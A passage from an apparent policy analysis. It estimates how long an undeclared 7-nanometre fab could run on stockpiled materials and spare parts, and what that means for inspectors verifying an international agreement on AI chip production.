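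But a scanner that misses its six-monthly service may keep printing for a while, with more stoppages and larger errors, so we can't work out from the service interval alone when it would become useless. McGuire is more cautious in his recommendation than in his claim about operation, predicting only that a servicing ban would probably cause China's advanced production to degrade. The House Select Committee wrote in 2025 that fabs without toolmakers' support could not keep their lines commercially competitive, but a secret fab with government funding doesn't need to be commercially competitive.

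Small alignment errors would matter long before a scanner stopped working. In multiple patterning, each exposure has to line up with the previous ones, and the NXT:1980i can align patterns printed on different machines to within 2.5 nanometres. If poor maintenance doubled that error, the scanner could be too inaccurate for a 7-nanometre chip's finest layers but still good enough for the coarser ones. The operator could then reserve the best machines for the finest layers, just as it could reserve the freshest photoresist for them.

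@lithos_graphein argues that a ban would backfire because Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese scanner maker, could then service ASML's machines, copy them part by part, and gain access to operating data that even the fabs running them can't see. If fabs can't read the data that engineers use to diagnose faults, losing ASML would hurt at first. But local engineers with hundreds of machines to study might eventually learn to do much of the servicing themselves.

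There is evidence that fabs adapt, but it is incomplete. Third-party engineers have improved old scanners in China, but ASML was still servicing machines there at the time. There seems to be no public case of a 7-nanometre fab running for a year or more without help from any foreign toolmaker.

A hidden fab would have to do without ASML's engineers from the start, since a visit from them would reveal it. Its operator would need a team that had already learned elsewhere how to install, align and repair the scanners. Without such a team, the fab might never make 7-nanometre chips, however many spare parts it had.

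A reasonable guess is that a fab with ordinary commercial stocks that suddenly lost all outside support would run for six to twelve months before machine problems seriously reduced output. A fab that had prepared, with trained engineers, donor scanners and a repair workshop, could perhaps run for two years before output fell far. Without repair or donors, two years at full production in the example with 200 kinds of part would take 26 spares of each, or 5,200 in all. An inspector who wants an upper bound should allow for five years at declining output, because each failed machine can supply parts for those still running.

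## How many months: a combined estimate

A fab stops when it runs out of any one input it can't replace. A well-prepared fab's machines might run for two years, but some of its liquids and gases expire within six months. With ordinary commercial stocks, the reference fab would run for one to three months. With a large stockpile, but using nothing past its nominal shelf life, it would run for three to nine months. If it also used expired materials that passed its tests, and the state made some inputs itself, it could run for 12 to 24 months.

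These ranges are original calculations, and many of the inputs are guesses. There seems to be no published estimate of how long a fab could run on stockpiled materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves the details of tracking chip production to future work. The closest comparison is the 2024 forecast by Patel and colleagues that Chinese fabs would be crippled within six months if they lost foreign tools and servicing. That forecast is not about materials, so it is a coincidence that it falls between three and nine months.

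### The inputs side by side

In the table, the lives of photoresist and slurry are counted from the day deliveries stop, assuming the stock is already three months old on average. The other lives are counted from manufacture.

| Input | Nominal life | Plausible usable life | A year's supply | Storage | Could a large industrial state make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | 6 months | 12 months (18 with very poor yields) | 14 m³ | 0–10 °C | Only with its own resist industry |
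| Polishing slurries | 6 months | 18 months | 480 m³ | Above freezing | Oxide slurries yes, copper slurries with difficulty |
| Diborane mixture | 6 months | 18 months at 4 °C | 200 cylinders | Cold, with ventilation and gas detectors | Yes |
| Germane, disilane, hexafluorobutadiene | 12 months | 2–3 years | Not estimated | Ventilation and gas detectors | Uncertain |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 2–3 years | Longer | 2,400 cylinders | Away from flammable gases | With a fluorine industry |
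| Tungsten hexafluoride | Probably 2–3 years | Longer if dry | 13–110 cylinders | Very dry cylinders | With a fluorine industry and tungsten |
| Precursors for atomic layer deposition | Unknown | Unknown | About 2 tonnes | Dry | Uncertain |
| Blank wafers | 18 months | 5 years | 350 m³ in boxes | Sealed boxes | With a wafer industry |
| Acids, solvents, developer | Varies | Years, if purified again | 1,200 m³ | Lined tanks | Yes |
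| Helium | No limit | No limit | 6,700 cylinders, or 670–1,300 with recycling | Tight valves | Only with suitable gas fields |
| Neon | No limit | No limit | 30–250 cylinders | Tight valves | Yes |
| Spare parts | Mostly 5 years or more | Longer for many parts | One container of wearing parts, plus spares | Dry | Some, but not scanner optics |

Most of the bulky inputs keep well, and most of the short-lived ones take up little room. Slurry is the exception because it is both bulky and short-lived. An operator with enough space and money can therefore stockpile more of almost any input, but would need chemists to extend shelf lives.

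The last column shows what a state could make if it prepared. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), a US government survey, companies named 78 wet chemicals whose domestic supply worried them. Sulphuric acid and isopropanol led the list, because the United States imports much of its ultrapure supply of both. A state with plenty of ordinary acid would still have to build purification plants before deliveries stopped.

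The table also leaves out some liquids that a fab spreads on wafers along with the resist, such as anti-reflective coatings and carbon-rich films used as etching masks. Many of them contain the solvents PGME and PGMEA, as photoresist does, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026). They probably age about as fast as photoresist, but there is little public evidence about them.

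### Ordinary commercial stocks

Commercial fabs hold enough material to cover a late shipment or a short crisis. A Taipei Times (2026) editorial says that Taiwanese chip companies raised their stocks of key materials to one to three months' worth after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. TrendForce puts major chipmakers' stocks at several weeks to a few months. It also repeats a newspaper's estimate that safety stocks and partial substitution from American suppliers could support chip output for about six months, but a hidden fab could not count on those suppliers.

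Kara (2026) gives a similar figure for helium in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, 60 to 90 days at East Asian fabs, and writes that these stocks were almost gone by late May 2026. According to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, the fabs kept running on helium from storage caverns and other countries, but a hidden fab might not have access to those sources.

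One to three months is therefore a reasonable range for this case. The fab would stop when the first input ran out. That would most likely be photoresist, because its short shelf life discourages fabs from holding much of it.

Suppose the fab has a full line and three months' supply of everything. Subtracting the three-month cycle time from that supply leaves no time to start wafers that the fab could finish, though careful scheduling would help a little. The 30,000 wafers in progress are half finished on average, so completing them takes as much material as making 15,000 new ones. The other half of the stock is enough to make another 15,000 wafers, or a month and a half of normal production.

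With only one month's supply, the fab should start no new wafers. If it gave priority to the wafers closest to completion, it could finish about 25,000 of the 30,000 already in progress. Both results assume that every layer uses the same amount of the scarce input. The fab would finish fewer wafers if most of that input were needed near the end of production.

### A prepared stockpile used within nominal shelf lives

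If the state has bought more than enough of every material but the fab throws away anything past its expiry date, the fab stops after about six months, when its photoresist and slurry expire.

The range around that figure comes from the shelf lives on the labels. If resists and slurries are already three months old when deliveries stop, those with a six-month life have three months left and those with a 12-month life have nine. Diborane could stop the fab just as early, because its six-month life starts when the supplier fills the cylinder. It would last the full six months only if the cylinders were freshly filled when deliveries stopped.

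A fab that runs for six months can finish only the wafers it starts in the first three. At the low end of the range, it can't finish any wafers, and at the high end it can finish those it starts in the first six months.

### A prepared stockpile used past its labels

A fab that requalifies old materials can keep running until they actually fail. If it relies on bought photoresist, it runs for about 12 months and can finish nine months' worth of wafer starts. That could be closer to 11 months' worth if the copper slurry lasts long enough to finish the wafers already past their finest layers.

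If a state made its own resist, from stored powders or in an existing industry, the next limit would be copper slurry, which might last 18 months. Diborane kept at 4 °C would last about as long, but the state could probably make its own. If it could also make copper slurry, the fab could run until its machines deteriorated, after about 24 months.

That would require a lot of work before the cutoff. TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK hynix typically need about a year to requalify a resist, even when the supplier changes only its raw materials. The fab would also need about 4,800 cylinders of nitrogen trifluoride for two years, unless the state made that too.

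Some machines would keep running after month 24. If the fab averaged half its normal output over the following three years, it could process another 180,000 wafers. By then it would depend more on the state's chemical industry than on its stockpile.

| Case | Endurance | What stops the fab | Months of finishable starts | Wafers completed, beginning with a full line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial stocks | 1–3 months | The smallest stock, probably photoresist | 0 (up to 1.5 with careful scheduling) | 25,000–45,000 |
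| Prepared stockpile, nominal lives | 3–9 months | Photoresist, slurry or diborane | 0–6 | 30,000–90,000 |
| Prepared stockpile, stretched lives and some home production | 12–24 months | Photoresist at 12 months, machines at 24 | 9–21 | 120,000–240,000 |

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a prepared fab that requalifies bought resist and runs for 12 months.

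| Change | Endurance | Months of finishable starts | Wafers completed, beginning with a full line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9 | 120,000 |
| Resist fails after 6 months | 6 months | 3 | 60,000 |
| Resist lasts 18 months | 18 months | 15 | 180,000 |
| State makes fresh resist and copper slurry | 24 months | 21 | 240,000 |
| Slurry fails after 9 months | 9 months | 6 | 90,000 |
| Cycle time is 7 months | 12 months | 5 | 120,000 |
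| Helium use is four times as high | 12 months | 9 | 120,000 |
| Fab starts half as many wafers | 12 months | 9 | 75,000 |

The photoresist's shelf life matters most. Extending it from 6 to 18 months multiplies by five the number of wafer starts that can be finished. A state that can make both resist and copper slurry could finish even more, but this reflects the same uncertainty about shelf life, since domestic production helps because purchased resist expires.

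Helium does not change the estimate if the fab recovers 80 percent of it. A stock that would last a year without recycling at the assumed rate of use would last only three months if the fab used four times as much. With 80 percent recovery, it would last 15 months. An outsider could easily underestimate helium use by that much, but the operator knows how much the fab uses. The operator may not know how well two-year-old resist prints a 7-nanometre chip, and perhaps nobody does.

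The 12-month figure may also be too optimistic, because it rests on a best guess for each material. The fab needs several ArF resists, several slurries and various coatings, and the first to fail can stop production. If the fab depends on ten short-lived products, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of lasting 12 months, the chance that all ten will last is about 35 percent. The operator could improve those odds by testing materials early and finding substitutes, but would probably have to do so before deliveries stopped.

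#### Cycle time

Three months may be too short a cycle time for a Chinese fab. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes.

The number of layers explains only two to three months of an eight-month cycle. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, put SMIC's 7-nanometre process at just over 60 lithography layers, and each layer usually takes 1 to 1.5 days. The rest of the cycle may be rework, packaging, or time spent waiting for machines or memory chips. If packaging takes one month, the wafers spend seven in the fab.

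If the line is full when deliveries stop, a seven-month cycle instead of a three-month one doesn't change the total number of wafers completed. By Little's law, the fab would have 70,000 wafers in progress instead of 30,000, and it would still complete 10,000 a month for 12 months. But only wafers started in the first five months would have time to finish, so a fab that began with an empty line would complete 50,000 wafers instead of 90,000.

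#### Running at half rate

Halving wafer starts doubles how long the stocks last but does not extend the materials' shelf life. A fab with three months of commercial stocks could then run for six months, by which time its resist would be reaching the end of its nominal life.

If a prepared fab's resist fails after 12 months, starting 5,000 wafers a month for nine months would yield 45,000 new wafers instead of 90,000. Wafers move faster through a less crowded line, but even if the cycle time fell to two months, the fab would gain only one more month of starts, for a total of 50,000.

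### From wafers to AI chips

The computing power the wafers provide depends on the size of each die, the piece of silicon that holds one copy of the circuit. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

A standard approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d is

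N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where A is the area of one die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies or 143 of the 950's. Both counts include defective dies.

The yield, or share of chips that work, is harder to establish. The earlier estimate of 80,000 chips a month used a 20 percent yield that the think tank CSIS reported for SMIC. Bloomberg reported about the same yield for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a forecast of 30 percent. The highest figure is nearly 40 percent for the 910C, which the *Financial Times* reported and Tsai and Li cite in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

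These figures may not all measure the same thing. A company can raise its yield by loosening its tests and selling slower chips, as Patel and colleagues explain, and a secret programme could do the same. The high figure is at least consistent with the defect rate that their sources in China gave, about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD),

where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.14 per square centimetre, 39 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work. A 20 percent yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre.

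The formula also shows why Huawei might have made its dies smaller. At the defect rate that leaves 20 percent of the 910C's dies working, 38 percent of the 950's smaller dies would work. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), a summary from a firm that takes chips apart to study them, also argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields.

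Packaging causes further losses. About 75 percent of 910Cs survive it, according to CSIS figures reported by Wccftech. The earlier estimate of about 48,000 H100-equivalents a month left out these losses. Including them lowers it to about 36,000.

| | 910C, 20% yield | 910C, 40% yield | 950, 38% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 32 | 54 |
| Chips per wafer after packaging | 6 | 12 | 20 |
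| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10 |
| H100-equivalents per month | 36,000 | 72,000 | 100,000 |

The advantage of the 950 is probably smaller than the table suggests. Its value of 0.5 is based on its specifications, while the 910C's 0.6 is based on DeepSeek's experience with the chip. Epoch AI's production totals imply a value of about 0.8 for the 910C based on its specifications. The 950 also seems to need separate dies for its connections, and SMIC makes it with a newer process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) forecasts low yields for large AI chips made with that process.

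Newer designs may not get much more performance from each wafer. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same manufacturing process as the 950. Most of the gain would then have to come from using more silicon in each chip, so each wafer would yield fewer chips.

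For the three cases, output would be as follows, if the fab begins with a full line and can get enough memory.

| Case | 910C at 20% yield | 950 at 38% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial stocks | 90,000–160,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000–450,000 |
| Prepared stockpile, nominal lives | 110,000–320,000 | 300,000–900,000 |
| Prepared stockpile, stretched lives and some home production | 430,000–860,000 | 1.2–2.4 million |

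These are large amounts for a hidden programme. Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, and a fab with a prepared stockpile could fill several of that size. But the amounts are small compared with legal production worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million.

### Memory and packaging

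The fab makes only the processor dies. Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or eight stacks of memory chips at 16 gigabytes per stack. At a 20 percent yield, the reference fab would make enough dies in a year for 960,000 packages, before packaging losses. Those packages would need 7.7 million HBM stacks.

China's own factories could not have supplied that many memory stacks in 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 packages. Even if the hidden programme got all of them, it would finish only about 110,000 H100-equivalents in a year, instead of 430,000.

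A state that set aside several million stacks of finished memory would not need a second hidden fab to make it. Finished memory chips should keep for years, at least as well as finished wafers in sealed bags. China had acquired about 13 million foreign stacks by the end of 2024, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026.

If it did build one, that fab would need its own resist, slurry, gases and spare parts, and a separate estimate of how long they would last. The fab would also have to start early, since Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip.

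The memory shortage may ease. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei has also designed one version of the 950 to use more widely available memory, though it has less than half the bandwidth of the memory in the other version.

Packaging also uses consumables. The processor and memory sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with copper wiring, and making it takes wafers, resist and copper slurry. Its features are much coarser than a processor's, so older materials should work. Memory makers also use temporary adhesives to hold thinned wafers, and these contain the same solvents as photoresist. China has a large packaging industry, so a Chinese programme could probably divert what it needed. This would be harder for a country such as the United States, which has less than 2 percent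 of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging.

### How ageing lowers yield before the fab stops

The age limits in these calculations make the end of production look more sudden than it would be. A fab whose resist is degrading can usually still print wafers, but fewer of the dies work.

Suppose resist causes no extra losses for six months, and each coat then ruins a growing share of the dies, reaching 1 percent at month 12 and 2 percent at month 18. These rates are invented to show how the losses build up over 60 coats.

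| Period | Average output compared with fresh resist | Equivalent months of normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 100% | 6 |
| Months 7–12 | 75% | 4.5 |
| Months 13–18 | 41% | 2.5 |

In this example, running for 18 months instead of 12 adds only two and a half months' worth of working dies. Old slurry would reduce the yield further. If each of 60 coats and 20 polishes ruins 1 percent of the dies, only 45 percent of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive.

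Smaller dies would help if the damage came from particles, because each die would be less likely to contain one. Particles that ruin 1 percent of the 910C's dies at each coat would ruin about 0.6 percent of the 950's. After 60 coats, 70 percent of the smaller dies would survive, compared with 55 percent of the larger ones. Smaller dies would help less if old resist printed lines of the wrong width, since that could ruin a whole wafer.

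The operator can test dies before packaging them, so bad ones needn't waste any memory. If memory is the bottleneck, the fab can lose many of its dies without reducing the number of finished AI chips. CXMT's forecast memory output for 2026 would supply about 21,000 packages a month, while the fab could supply dies for 80,000 at a 20 percent yield. The yield would have to fall to about 5 percent before the programme ran short of dies, and in the invented example it is still 6 percent at month 18.

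## What the estimate means for inspectors

Inspectors who watched only what a country's fabs buy would see nothing unusual while a hidden fab ran on its stockpile. A well-prepared fab using bought photoresist could run this way for about a year. Watching supplies still limits the fab's total output, but an agreement would need other methods to find the fab early.

### What the proposals cover

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines three ways to detect an undeclared fab. Satellite imagery and other intelligence could reveal signs of construction. Inspectors could monitor suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines. They could also carry out challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspicious sites. Baker offers these methods, based on nuclear arms control, as an illustration and not a recommendation.

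*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a more ambitious draft treaty. An international body would monitor chip production and its "key inputs" so that nobody could set up an unmonitored supply chain. Any fab the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Even members would need approval from a council led by the United States and China before selling each other the equipment to make these chips.

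Scher and colleagues name only one input as a starting point, EUV lithography machines, and the reference fab has none. The list of inputs would have to include immersion scanners, their spare parts and ArF photoresist for inspectors to catch a 7-nanometre process that doesn't use EUV.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives silicon wafers as its example of a material to restrict. Wafers are a poor choice against a state that has prepared, because they keep for years and chipmakers have had millions to spare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes inventory audits in fab inspections, but questions whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That is a good reason not to track helium or sulphuric acid, which have many uses outside chipmaking. The objection is weaker for ArF resist, which is used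 almost entirely in chipmaking, though for phone processors and memory chips as well as AI chips.

None of these proposals seems to consider a stockpile of fab materials. Scher and colleagues worry about stockpiles of finished chips, not materials. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and sorted their measures for controlling new chips into 11 types, none of which is about materials.

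Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if an agreement fully controls new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden computing power only at the start, because no new chips can reach hidden sites later. That assumption would fail if an undeclared fab had stockpiled materials, because it could keep making chips for about a year after the initial search.

They don't consider this gap pressing, because they expect covert fabs to remain infeasible for some years. But they warn that fab controls will weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. A smaller fab's materials would be easier to store and harder to spot in sales records, but they would age just as fast. A fab a tenth the size of the reference fab would use about 120 litres of resist a month, and its stock would still become unusable after about a year.

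### How long supply monitoring is blind

When a hidden fab's stock runs out, inspectors have a chance to catch it if its operators try to buy more, but they may never learn that it existed if it stops running. Supply monitoring is therefore better at limiting a hidden fab's output than at revealing that the fab exists. For a prepared fab that runs for 12 months, the limit is between about 430,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip and whether there is enough memory.

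The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets timeliness goals for how quickly it must notice a violation. These goals depend on how long a state would need to turn a material into parts for a weapon. The traditional goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to meet these goals.

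Chip inspectors could set a similar goal by choosing how much hidden computing power they want to prevent. Suppose the amount is 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal. If the hidden fab starts with an empty line, its first wafers take three months, and packaging the chips takes perhaps one more. The fab then needs one to three months to reach 100,000, so inspectors would have to find it within five to seven months. If its line were already full, they would have two to four months.

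A lower limit on cluster size leaves inspectors even less time. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the lower yield, the reference fab gets enough dies for such a cluster from five wafers, which it can turn out in about 20 minutes once its line is full. With a limit that low, inspectors can't rely on a resist shortage to stop a fab before it has made enough chips to exceed it.

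The IAEA's record suggests that the first warning of an undeclared fab would probably come from outside routine inspections. Baker looked at the four states in which the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. The fourth state, Iraq, had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusual powers there.

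Nuclear inspectors can also detect particles that uranium enrichment gives off, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A fab might be an exception, because its exhaust contains traces of fluorinated gases that few other industries release. But scrubbers remove most of these gases, and declared fabs release the same ones, so it is unclear whether inspectors could detect a small hidden fab this way.

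Supply audits could still help inspectors decide where to focus. Baker notes that the IAEA relaxes its timeliness goals and inspects declared sites less often once it is confident that a state has no undeclared facilities, because there would be nowhere to use diverted material. Similarly, inspectors who were sure that no hidden fab existed would have little reason to account for every bottle of resist at declared fabs.

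### Purchases before the agreement

States would probably have plenty of warning before an agreement took effect. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rules arrived in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations over an AI treaty would probably take longer than six months, and much of the process would be public.

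Ageing limits what a state can do with that warning. It could buy wafers, helium and spare parts years ahead, but resist bought two years before the agreement would be nearly useless by the time it began. The 12-month estimate assumes a year's supply of resist that is only three months old on average when deliveries stop. A state buying at a steady rate would have to buy all of it in the last six months before deliveries stop.

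Such purchases would show up in sales records for individual products, though national customs totals are too coarse to reveal them. Buying the reference fab's annual supply of 14,400 litres over six months would add 2,400 litres a month. That is a third of the amount SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity at 7 nanometres and below would use, about 7,200 litres a month. Only a handful of companies, most of them Japanese, make high-end ArF resist. Baker's idea of monitoring suppliers' sales would therefore be more useful if suppliers also had to hand over their records for the year or two before the agreement.

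A surge in sales wouldn't prove anyone had broken the rules, because chipmakers also stock up when they fear shortages or sanctions, as they did with wafers after the pandemic. But inspectors would know how much material they had to account for and could ask the buyer where it went. The IAEA once asked Syria about a purchase of material, and Syria answered that it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Baker uses the case to show that states can find it hard to invent a convincing explanation.

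### What repeat purchases reveal

To run a hidden fab on imported resist for longer than a year, a state would have to keep buying more. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provides a model for monitoring such purchases. Iran had to notify the UN Security Council and get approval before importing a wide range of nuclear-related goods. Baker calls this procurement channel the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. If a similar channel covered ArF resist, copper slurry and scanner parts, a hidden fab could get them only through smuggling, domestic production or diversion from declared fabs.

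To detect diversion, inspectors could compare how much resist each declared fab receives with how many wafers it makes. If declared fabs making 60,000 advanced wafers a month also supplied the reference fab, they would receive about a sixth more resist than their own output required. Inspectors would need to know the normal use per wafer to within perhaps 10 percent. No chipmaker seems to publish that figure, but inspectors with access to the fabs could measure it at the coating machines. Supplying a fab a tenth the size of the reference fab would divert less than 2 percent of the resist, an amount that spills, test wafers and expired bottles could easily account for.

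| Input | How long a prepared fab could go without buying more | Who else buys it | Value to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | 6–12 months, or 18 with very poor yields | Other chipmakers | High |
| Copper slurry | 6–18 months | Other chipmakers | High |
| Immersion scanner parts | Perhaps two years, but unpredictable | Other chipmakers | High, with few suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | As long as the stock lasts | Makers of AI chips | High, if counted at the start |
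| Blank wafers | Up to 5 years | All chipmakers | Low |
| Helium | As long as the stock lasts | Hospitals, laboratories and many others | Low |

### What states would declare at the start

Inspectors need a starting figure to audit a fab's stock. If they first count the photoresist in a warehouse six months into an agreement, they can't tell whether bottles removed before then went into declared wafers or somewhere else.

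Scher and colleagues propose an opening declaration for chips. Each state would have 120 days to register all its chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. States could do the same for the most revealing fab materials. Those entries would need batch numbers and manufacturing dates as well as quantities, because a fresh litre of resist is far more useful to a hidden fab than one that expires next month.

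The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for declaring and restricting ingredients. Scher and colleagues point out that it obliges its members to control the production, acquisition, retention, transfer and use of listed precursors, which are chemicals that could be used to make weapons.

The 120-day deadline is long compared with ordinary commercial stocks, which last one to three months. A hidden fab that relied on those stocks could use them up before the first declaration was due. A fab that had stockpiled 12 months of materials would have used about a third of them by then. A shorter deadline for resist would be reasonable, since a chipmaker already has to know what resist it has in cold storage and when that resist expires. Updates every 90 days would fit well with a three-month cycle time.

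Declarations would mainly cover stocks that states aren't trying to hide, since a state that planned to cheat would leave its secret store off the list. But its declaration would still have to agree with its suppliers' sales records, its customs data and the output of its declared fabs, and a mismatch with any of them would give inspectors a reason to ask for access.

Declared stocks also matter because a state might openly leave the agreement and run all its fabs at full speed. Scher and colleagues call this breakout, and would let the council limit annual chip production to slow it. Limits on fab materials could help too. If other countries stopped deliveries when the state withdrew, its fabs would have only their stocks and whatever the state could make itself. A chipmaker with three months of resist could then finish the wafers on its line but not many more.

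Limits on stocks would make fabs more vulnerable to shortages. Korean chipmakers got through the helium shortage of 2026 partly because they had several months' supply. To avoid this problem, an agreement could limit stocks of short-lived inputs such as resist, which chipmakers don't keep in large amounts anyway, but not helium.

### Would a cheat hoard chips instead?

A state planning to cheat might hoard finished chips instead of running a hidden fab. The chips should keep for years in sealed packaging, and the state could install them in a hidden data centre whenever it wanted. It would not need a clean room, resist or lithography engineers.

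Chips are also far easier to store than the materials used to make them. IFP reports that Huawei bought more than two million advanced chip dies through shell companies, in violation of American export controls. Two million dies are enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses, which would equal about 450,000 H100s. The reference fab would need a full year to match that by making the older chip. Before packaging, two million dies the size of the 910C's would have a total volume of about one cubic metre. A year's materials for the fab include about 2,000 cubic metres of liquids and boxed wafers, plus thousands of gas cylinders.

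Smuggling shows how many chips can escape official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate combines cases of chips leaving legal supply chains with reports on the Chinese grey market. The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that known cases are about a quarter of the total.

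Most of these chips are probably running in company data centres rather than sitting in a stockpile, and many of their owners had no reason to hide them from the Chinese government, since selling them is legal in China. But a government could use the same routes to build a secret stock, or take over chips that had already dropped out of the manufacturers' records.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers how many chips a state could hide under a deal in which the United States and China move almost all their AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the group expects the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Auditors in the chip factories would track new ones. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents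 worldwide at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 3 million. The covert project in one branch of the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000.

The table compares several amounts with the output of the reference fab. The shorter times are for the newer Ascend 950, and the longer ones are for the 910C at a 20 percent yield. All the times assume a full line and enough memory.

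| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Months for the fab to make as many |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the largest alleged smuggling case | 141,000 | 1–4 |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 3–8 |
| Dies that Huawei bought through shell companies | 450,000 | 5–13 |
| Covert project in one branch of *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 5–14 |
| Smuggled to China through 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 7–18 |
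| Smuggled to China through 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 16–44 |
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips in 2029 | 3 million | 30–83 |

For a state that can get finished chips, a hidden fab is a slow and risky way to obtain more. The largest alleged diversion case, in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, involves as many chips as the fab would make in one to four months. A materials stockpile is also a poor long-term reserve. A state could use chips after five years in a warehouse, but it would have to turn its resist into chips within about a year. This is a serious disadvantage because Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary.

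A materials stockpile could still be worth having for a state that can make chips but can't buy enough of them, such as China when American export controls were tight. It could also be worth having for a state that doesn't want expensive chips to sit idle. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hoarding 430,000 of them would tie up more than $13 billion and keep the chips from the state's own AI companies. A year's wafers for the reference fab cost at most about $35 million, and the other materials probably don't change the comparison much. The savings would be largest for a state that already had a suitable fab and could somehow keep it off its declaration, since a new one would cost billions.

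The third situation arises if inspectors become very good at finding chips. If only 0.1 percent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, the state would have 200,000, and the reference fab could double that in two to six months. If 1.5 percent, or 3 million, stayed hidden, a year of the fab's output would add only 14 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 3 million would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. An extra year of fab output would probably not change that estimate much. It would matter more to the scenario's smaller covert project, roughly doubling or tripling its computing power.

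Inspectors should therefore put existing chips, dies and memory first. Fab materials become more important as those stocks come under control, much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to matter more once a violation requires less computing power.

### A state that makes its own inputs

Monitoring supplies at the border would fail against a state that made everything its fab needed. No state can do that for a 7-nanometre process today, but China is trying. Semafor reports that a Chinese self-sufficiency project, which some have compared to the Manhattan Project, aims to produce working chips by 2028, though China still can't make chips as good as Nvidia's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain as an exception to their argument that chip production is easy to monitor.

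Domestic production would extend the blind period, but inspectors could shift their attention from the border to the few factories that make the inputs. If they could audit the output of Nata Opto-electronic, China's only reported commercial supplier of immersion ArF resist, they would learn almost as much as from a foreign supplier's sales records. They would also want to track the polymers and photoacid generators used to make the resist, some of which China still imports.

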